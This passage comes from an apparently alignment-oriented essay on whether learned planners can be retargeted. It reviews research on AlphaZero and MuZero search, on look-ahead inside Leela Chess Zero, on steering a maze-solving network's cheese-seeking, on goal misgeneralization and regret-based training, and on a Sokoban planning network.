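Before each move, the program builds a tree of positions that might follow, adding one position at a time. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out the steps for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. AlphaZero's are nearly the same:

1. Select a path. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position outside the tree.
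2. Expand the tree by adding that position.
3. Evaluate the position. The network computes its value v and the probabilities P for the moves available there.
4. Back up the result. The search goes back along the path, includes the new value in the average for each move and adds one to each move's count.

The score in step 1 is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of move a so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The number c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves the policy favours, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. In board games, MuZero repeats the four steps 800 times. The program is more likely to play a move the search has tried more often, and in competition such programs usually play the move with the highest count.

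Most of these quantities depend on training for winning:

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Selection formula | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Position that follows a move | Rules of the game | Learned for winning |
| Score at the end of a game | Rules of the game | Learned for winning |
| Value v | Learned for winning | Learned for winning |
| Policy P | Learned for winning | Learned for winning |
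| Average Q | Computed from v and final scores | Computed from v and predicted rewards |
| Counts N | Depend on P and Q | Depend on P and Q |

### Playing for pawns

The argument about Stockfish used the goal of having as many pawns as possible after forty moves. AlphaZero has the exact rules of chess, so an editor could easily make it stop at move forty and count the pawns. But a search of 800 positions that starts at move ten will rarely get near move forty. The old value network would still evaluate almost every position, so the program would play to win and start saving pawns only shortly before move forty.

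Suppose the editor also had a perfect value network for the new goal, but kept the old policy. The program has two legal moves. One exchanges pawns and wins the game, but leaves the program with four of its eight pawns. The other is a quiet move that keeps six. Under the new goal, the exchange has a value of 0.5 and the quiet move 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. The old policy, trained for winning, gives the exchange a probability of 98 per cent and the quiet move 2 per cent.

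An untried move has a Q of 0, so the quiet move's score is just its bonus, which is tiny. By the formula above, the search tries the exchange about 480 times before it tries the quiet move once. It then finds that the quiet move has the higher value and spends the remaining 320 or so simulations on it. The program still plays the exchange because the search tried it more often. If the policy had given both moves equal probabilities, the search would have tried the quiet move by its third simulation.

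Even making the engine lose on purpose takes more than reversing the sign of v, because the value network estimates what will happen if both players keep trying to win. −v would rate a strong position as nearly hopeless for a player who wants to lose, even though that player can give away the queen from almost any position.

An editor could remove the old preferences by giving every move the same probability and replacing the value estimate v with the results of random moves played to the end of the game, but this would leave a very weak player. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet it did not lose any of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which directs the search towards promising moves.

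The training method transfers between goals much better than the trained network does. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The chess network overtook Stockfish after four hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the practice games. Someone with that much hardware could probably train a strong player to keep its pawns this way, but that would mean building a new player instead of retargeting the old one.

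### What MuZero's model can leave out

MuZero is harder to retarget because it also learns a model of the game. One network encodes the current board or screen as a set of activations called the hidden state. A second predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and an action. A third computes the policy and value from a hidden state. DeepMind trained all three together to predict rewards, values and the search's choices up to five steps ahead. As Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, this training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

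To count pawns inside MuZero's search, an editor would therefore have to find them in the hidden state. Much of that information is probably there, because pawns matter for winning. A goal such as "keep the rook that started on the left" could be harder. Once the two rooks have moved around, which one started on the left doesn't affect winning, so training doesn't reward recording it in the hidden state.

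Giving every move the same probability, the repair that worked for AlphaZero's policy, could also cause a new problem in MuZero. AlphaZero uses the rules to exclude illegal moves throughout its search tree. MuZero checks legality only for the current position, and deeper in the tree it relies on its policy network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur. With equal probabilities, the search would start to explore illegal moves, whose outcomes the model has never learned to predict.

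Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory of what such a model can safely leave out. Planning programs often estimate the value of a state s by looking one step ahead:

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that a policy π chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over the possible actions and next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same result in this calculation.

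For example, suppose a chess move leads to position X, but a model predicts position Y. Neither position brings an immediate reward. If v measures the prospect of winning and is 0.6 for both positions, the calculation gives 0.6γ either way, so the mistake does no harm. But if v counts pawns, and X has six while Y has four, the same mistake changes the result.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the policies and value functions they must serve become more varied, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. A model that serves only one goal can therefore be wrong in many ways. The 2026 position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* concludes that researchers should state which policies, value functions and outcomes a model is meant to be accurate for.

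The position paper adds that much recent work on world models has rediscovered this problem without building on the earlier answers. One of those answers, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), interprets a simplified form of MuZero's training as a way of learning a value-equivalent model. That raised the question of how accurate MuZero's model is in practice, and for which policies.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar behaviour

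In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The errors were close to zero for the next step or so and grew as the model predicted further ahead, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

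In another test, He and colleagues gave every action the same probability and replaced the value network with random sequences of actions inside the learned model. These are the changes described above for repairing AlphaZero, but here the goal stayed the same. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. Restoring the policy helped, partly because it kept the search on paths where the model was accurate.

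So the policy and the model depend on each other. A new goal would need a new policy, which would take the search to states where the model is less reliable. This evidence comes from three fairly simple environments, and MuZero's model can be much better than it was in those. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched 100 times longer than in training, though that search still used a policy trained for winning.

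Later work suggests ways to prepare a model for a change of goal. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. The extra task did not weaken its play in Go or Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The reconstructed boards were accurate for familiar positions, but they blurred after 20 imagined moves and contained wrong stones in unfamiliar positions. In chess, someone changing the goal could use a reconstructed board like this to count pawns. The result doesn't show what an ordinary MuZero retains, because the extra training pushed the hidden state to describe the whole board.

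Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero with new reward functions. Adding self-supervised prediction tasks to its training helped considerably on new levels of familiar games. It helped less when MuZero trained on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm and then faced tasks with rewards it had never encountered.

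Another approach is to choose the model with several goals in mind. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, studied simple models for planning medical treatment. A model trained only to support decisions about low blood pressure may predict blood pressure well but little else. Many models can support those decisions equally well, so the researchers looked for one that also works for a range of other rewards. Models chosen this way did better than the alternatives when the reward changed, but someone has to specify the range of rewards in advance.

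A model can also keep learning after the change. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), researchers froze one agent's world model while the agent's policy continued to improve. Late in training, the frozen model's most clear-cut comparisons between actions were right 53 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 93 per cent for a model that kept learning. The goal never changed, so the change in policy alone made the frozen model unreliable.

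### Leela without its tree search

By the end of training, MuZero played Atari games well even when it followed its policy network without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, much as chunking in Soar turns the result of planning into a rule. The network might have stored good responses or learned to look ahead internally. Researchers have studied this question in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

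*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's network with the tree search switched off. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between squares.

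The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

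In this example, Leela has to choose the knight move. If it looks ahead, information about h4, where the rook will land, should affect that choice. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. They chose alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

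They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of that connection is a single number. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

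Finally, they trained a probe to predict the destination square of the third move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results show that Leela also uses this information.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the seventh move, the player's fourth turn. The effects were weaker for later moves and depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight example. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect. Another head had a larger effect in positions that did not lead to checkmate.

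Cruz also studied positions with two roughly equally good lines of play. Disrupting the squares of one line made Leela more likely to choose the other, often even when the disrupted square belonged to the third move. This behavior is closer to search than following a single line would be, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### Search or patterns?

A critic of the original study argued that all of its evidence fits a network that has memorised patterns spanning several moves. Such a pattern would include the squares that pieces need to reach later, so disrupting those squares would disrupt the pattern. A real search algorithm should also work in unusual positions.

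The critic therefore tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike ordinary games. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It solved long checkmates more often than short ones, even though longer ones should be harder to calculate. Its estimated chance of winning was only about 40 per cent in the checkmate problems it solved, compared with 30 per cent in those it missed. If it had calculated the checkmate, its estimate should have been close to 100 per cent. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation accounts for little of Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might combine many patterns with occasional look-ahead.

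Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have chosen the first move because it was a natural one, without calculating the win. The original study removed puzzles that the weaker network could solve, to try to exclude such cases. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might explain only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of the network's weights probably store knowledge and patterns.

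The two positions are therefore fairly close. The patching results are good evidence that future moves affect some of Leela's choices, and the composed problems are good evidence that Leela does not reliably calculate to the end. Neither set of results shows that Leela has a general search procedure that would work with another goal.

The critic suggested an experiment that would better test this: training Leela further on helpmates, in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, and measuring how quickly it learns. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer well to the new goal, while patterns for beating an opponent who resists should be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition.

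### What the experiments edited

The experiments by Jenner and colleagues and by Cruz disrupted information about future moves, which mostly made Leela worse at finding the right move. This is like interfering with the warehouse robot's planned path while leaving the request for a red box alone. In the AXRP interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said his team had no result in which adding a vector from a probe made the network choose a different move. The team also hadn't determined whether Leela starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares for it, or considers possible first moves and evaluates what follows. Only the first method would involve anything like an internal target.

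None of these Leela studies found or replaced the objective of winning. Reversing the network's estimate of its winning chances would not fully replace that objective. The reversal would steer a tree search that uses the estimate toward losing positions, but the network on its own would still choose the same moves, because it computes its move probabilities and this estimate as two separate outputs of the same layers.

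The two outputs can also disagree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the last layers replaced it with a safer one. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97 per cent of them Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than after the move it chose.

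Sandmann and colleagues then changed what the network favours, which is the closest any of these experiments came to editing a goal. They measured how strongly Leela's move probabilities favoured reducing the opponent's threats, found the direction in the activations that increased this preference, and shifted the activations the opposite way in a late layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of puzzles that it had originally solved in a middle layer and then got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

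Reducing Leela's caution helped it win more puzzles, so it was still playing to win. The same method could be used to strengthen a preference for keeping pawns. But the method measures only how a position changes after one move, so Leela might avoid giving up a pawn on the current move but not search for a line of play that keeps the most pawns until move forty.

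## A maze-solving network steered by editing its activations

The Leela experiments left the objective of winning unchanged. In a smaller network that solves mazes, researchers moved the target by overwriting a single activation, and the agent often walked to a square they had chosen. This network has no input for a goal and no hand-written search around it, so its behaviour depends entirely on what it learned in training.

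### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Their agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese, which ends the episode.

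In the simplest version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers later put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner. They also trained networks with the cheese placed randomly within a larger region around that corner. The larger the region, the more often the mouse reached cheese elsewhere after training, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

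Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that a network may not have a single goal to find. Their networks, like AlphaZero's, have one output for choosing actions (the policy) and another for estimating future reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The reward estimate became high near that wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had learned to go right while the reward estimate had learned to favour the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

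Langosco and colleagues stress that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can navigate competently to the wrong place without any internal search.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input, using the same weights for every patch. At each step, the network receives an image of the whole maze and gives a probability for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current image alone.

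The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. Often the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out together and then fork. Mini and colleagues call the fork the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. Someone who always guessed that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, using three distances:

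- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful for predicting this, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier essay by largely the same team, gives an example. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

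The third distance is the most surprising, because a planner that minimized steps would not need a distance measured through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that cheese appearing nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. The evidence is fairly thin, since dropping the third distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. They are more cautious about its influence than about that of the number of steps.

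"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. A comment under the earlier essay adds that the network must have learned more than "go to the corner", because in training a mouse that reached the 5 by 5 region still had to find the cheese inside it. The network therefore does not seem to have a single wrong goal in place of the right one, and replacing one target might leave other influences on its behaviour intact.

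### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid over the picture, making 32,768 activations in all. The team noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and mostly negative ones elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese this way.

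To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and more when it is not.

| Position of the cheese in the second maze | Most likely action at the decision square changed (200 mazes) | Average change in action probabilities over all squares (30 mazes) |
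|---|---|---|
| Same place | 11% | 0.88% |
| Elsewhere | 40% | 1.26% |

The cheese's position made little difference for eleven other channels, where the average change was 0.60 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.54 per cent with it in a random place.

These results show that the eleven channels influence the mouse's route and that much of this influence comes from the cheese's position. The 11 per cent figure suggests that the channels also carry some other information. Turner also found the averages over all squares weaker than expected, but such averages can hide large changes at a few important squares.

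The position of the copied cheese also mattered. When it was near the top-right corner, the mouse tended to go to it. When it was far from that corner, for example in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The mouse therefore responded to the copied cheese much as it did to real cheese, which it also sometimes ignored.

### Moving the target by hand

Mini and colleagues also tried writing a position in directly instead of copying one from another maze. At every step, they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the channel's grid corresponding to their chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. The grid is coarser than the maze, which can be up to 25 by 25 squares, so one activation does not correspond exactly to one square.

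To measure how well this works, they used the normalized path probability. Suppose the shortest path to a target takes t steps. At each square sᵢ on the path, the network gives some probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ) to the action that follows the path. The measure is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Taking the t-th root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they have more steps. If every correct step has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 for a path of any length.

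On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. These mazes did not contain the real cheese, so it could not interfere with the edit.

These figures do not mean that the mouse reached its target 65 or 70 per cent of the time. If a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes 19 of them with a probability of 0.99 but makes the correct turn at the one fork with a probability of 0.01, the normalized path probability is still 0.79, although the mouse would follow the whole path less than 1 per cent of the time. The measure is more useful for comparing edits than for judging how reliable any one of them is.

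The edits should also be compared with the unedited network, which may reach some squares anyway because they lie on the way to the corner. A heatmap by Mini and colleagues shows that the unedited network's path probabilities are higher near the route from the bottom left of the maze to the top right. In a further test, editing seven of the eleven channels raised the average probability of reaching a square, whatever its distance from that route. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits.

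This last result is one reason Turner and colleagues call the network's goal representation redundant and distributed. If the eleven channels were the network's only record of where the cheese is, editing them should work about as well as moving the cheese. It doesn't, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the team did not find. Editing several channels also worked better than making a larger edit to channel 55, and setting all of channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese. An editor who wanted full control would have to change every copy of the target, as with the goal test and heuristic in A*.

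Retargeting worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. A member of the team roughly estimated that, in the largest mazes, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time for targets in the top left and 14 per cent for targets in the bottom right. When it failed, the mouse often went to the top right as usual. The old destination therefore still strongly influenced the mouse, even though the edit had nothing to do with that corner.

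### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The team also used steering vectors, which change all 32,768 activations at this layer. To compute the "cheese vector", they put the mouse at its starting square and ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then subtracted v at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. At the starting square, this must have the same effect as removing the cheese, because h(with cheese) − v = h(without cheese). Across 100 mazes, subtracting v also greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, even though the activations there are different and the equation doesn't guarantee the effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the effect did not come from merely disturbing the network.

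Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If the network has already detected the cheese, a stronger signal may add nothing. Grietzer's suggestion would also explain why the vector works in other mazes only if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position. In some mazes, but not all, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese.

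In a follow-up essay, Turner describes a second vector, for the top-right corner. The mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the very corner of the grid. To compute the vector, Turner ran the network on the same maze with and without such a path and took the difference in activations. In several mazes where the mouse had settled in a dead end near the corner, adding the vector made it go all the way to the corner.

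This vector often worked in other mazes, but a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Making the vector many times stronger eventually broke the mouse's behaviour. Subtracting it had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain. Using the two vectors together could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

Turner then tested the cheese vector on the networks trained with larger or smaller cheese regions. Subtracting it worked in every network whose mouse went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 region, where the mouse rarely did so. The method therefore works in more than one network, but both vectors only strengthen or weaken influences that the network already had, without giving it a new kind of target.

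### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

One commenter on the original essay asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it could be the network's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's model of the cheese's location, and that channel 55 changes in this way.

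The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, whose location depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. By this definition, changing the cheese location that the network represents is one way to change the motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motivation.

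The channels don't all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 worked much like editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. Turner and colleagues therefore thought of the channels as gates, each leading to a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. This is some evidence against a single neutral record of the cheese's position, but the team did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

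The commenter agreed that motivation must consist of simpler parts and that editing a belief can redirect behaviour, but argued that this would not give people reliable control over a more capable agent. If the planner is complicated enough, there may be no dependable way to make it "put the red balls in the blue basket" by changing what it believes about the world. The commenter thought some agents might have another part, such as a utility function, that would allow such control. Turner agreed, and did not think Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search was practical for a highly advanced AI. He was more interested in how training forms motivations.

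I think the belief interpretation fits the experiments better. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it does little when the cheese is already visible. None of the edits to channel 55 makes the mouse look for a different object or avoid part of the maze. But cheese was the network's only source of reward, so the network may have no separate representation of what to seek, which would fit the team's reply.

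In the warehouse example, the test was to watch what the agent does once it reaches the wrong place. That test is difficult to apply here because the researchers reapply the edit at every step, so the mouse cannot correct the false location by seeing that the square is empty. The network also cannot remember having been there.

### Does the network search?

The mouse finds its way through mazes it has never encountered, so the network must combine information about walls across the picture. A convolutional network could do this without comparing routes, for example by marking dead ends layer by layer until only the path to a target remained. Whether this counts as search depends on the definition, and the experiments don't show which method the network uses.

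The edits enter the computation before the network can have worked out a route between distant parts of the maze. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the picture. By the edited layer, cheese in the top-left corner can affect at most 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100. The edits therefore probably change an input to the network's path-finding, whatever form that takes.

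Another commenter proposed a way to find where planning begins. Erasing the cheese from the picture would make the network behave as though there were no cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector in an early layer should do much the same, as long as the network is still only interpreting the image there. Planning might start at the layer where the subtraction stops working. Knowing this would be useful, but it would not show whether the network finds a path by search or in some other way.

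The influence of straight-line distance is some evidence against a search that only compares path lengths. It doesn't rule out a search with an imperfect heuristic, or a mixture of path-finding and simple attraction to nearby cheese. Retargeting worked without settling this question because the editor only needed to know where the network represents a location, not how the network uses it.

### Transformers with a map of the maze

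In some maze-solving transformers, the goal and the map are easier to tell apart. For *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained models on mazes written as text. Each maze is a semicolon-separated list of every open connection between neighbouring squares, followed by the start and the target. The model writes the path one square at a time. The two models they studied, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of their mazes.

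Spies and colleagues found attention heads in the first layer that gather information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon after it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features corresponded to individual connections in the maze. When they switched one on, the model could write a path through an opening that was not in the text.

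This edit changes a belief about the maze. The target stays the same, but the model plans as though a wall had disappeared. Anyone who wants to change the goal can write a different target in the text, as with the goal inputs of the earlier learned planners. The cheese network has no separate goal input, because it gets its target from the same picture as the walls, and only in the form of cheese.

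The transformer edits were unreliable. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them, but in Stan adding them succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. Removing them never worked in Stan, because the test needed mazes with more connections than Stan could handle. Stan represents each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and a general one for semicolons. Spies and colleagues suggest that this use of two features explains why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single direction found by a probe had failed.

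Subtracting the cheese vector worked but adding it did not, whereas in the transformers adding vectors usually worked better. There may be no general rule about whether it is easier to add information to a network or remove it.

### Preventing the wrong goal during training

Another way to deal with a wrong goal is to keep the network from learning it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can fail to prevent this even when the two goals lead to different places in some mazes. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. If the best possible score in a maze is 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may therefore produce this policy.

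Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a maze θ and the score of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

A second program, the adversary, picks the mazes with the highest regret, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

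In a maze experiment modelled on the one by Langosco and colleagues, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods prevented this with 1 per cent, and some with less. The most advanced method creates new mazes by making small changes to high-regret ones. When it was also given the exact best possible score, it worked at every non-zero proportion tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

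In practice, the adversary usually has to estimate the best possible score from what the agent has achieved so far. This caused trouble in a harder task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests but is rewarded only for opening the chests. High scores were rare in the mazes that separated the two goals, so the estimates were poor, and training with the most flexible adversary worked less well than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the mazes that matter and that designers can generate those mazes, so it would not help with a situation nobody could simulate.

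### What retraining leaves behind

A network that has learned the wrong goal could also be trained further with a different reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents pursue after such training. They trained agents to find an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to find a second object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 possible objects, including some with new shapes and colours, made 276 pairs.

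Brown and Young used 108 agents for the main analysis. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between most of these objects in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object in a pair the agent would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs not used to fit them.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a smaller test, in which a mouse trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. They tested only one pair of objects, so their result is weak evidence about shapes and colours in general. Still, the disagreement suggests that it is hard to guess which feature of a target a network will learn to pursue.

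After the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their original target, even those the new target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new target's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model of training. It describes an object by a list of features φ and gives it the value

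value = φ · Sw

Here w is a list of ten numbers that training changes, and S is a fixed matrix that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. Training on a new target changes w only in the direction that raises the target's value fastest, and stops once that value is high enough. This process doesn't return the old target's value to zero. If the shared feature already makes the new target valuable, w hardly changes.

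Brown and Young fitted S and a few other settings across 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model predicted the agents' preferences better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. They trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so other networks may behave differently.

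Unlike the edits to channel 55, retraining changes the network's weights. If the old target can still influence an agent after 3 million steps of training on a new one, it is less surprising that the mouse so often went back to the top-right corner after an edit to a single activation.

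## A Sokoban network that plans: targets, plans and values in the same channels

The mouse experiments did not settle whether the maze network searches for a path. Researchers know much more about a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have read its plans from its activations, changed those plans, and worked out what many of its weights do to build them. They have explained enough of the network to show where its current goal comes from, but they have not yet given it a new one.

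### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a grid until they are all on marked squares called targets. It moves one square at a time, and stepping into a box pushes the box one square ahead. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have an 8 by 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets, and any box can go on any target.

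Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM or DRC, in 2019. Like the maze network, it has convolutional layers whose channels are grids laid over the picture. It also has a memory, which the maze network lacks, because each layer keeps its activations and uses them again at the next step. The version called DRC(3,3) has three such layers, with 32 channels each, and runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run through the three layers is called a tick.

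Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters, which other researchers can download. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure.

The network still behaves as though it plans. Showing it the opening picture six extra times before it moves raises the share of levels it solves from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent at medium difficulty, and from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent on hard levels. In the levels it solves only with this extra time, it otherwise pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which may block the rest of the solution.

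The network also learned to gain computing time by walking in circles, which it often does at the start of a level. *Pacing outside the box*, an essay by the same team, reports that 75 per cent of the circles in the first five steps disappear when the network is given extra time to compute. A reader of the essay asked how anyone knew that the network used this time to search, since it might instead be analysing the picture more thoroughly, as a deeper network would.

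### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, answered this by looking for the plan itself. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and fitted probes to predict two things about each square of the board:

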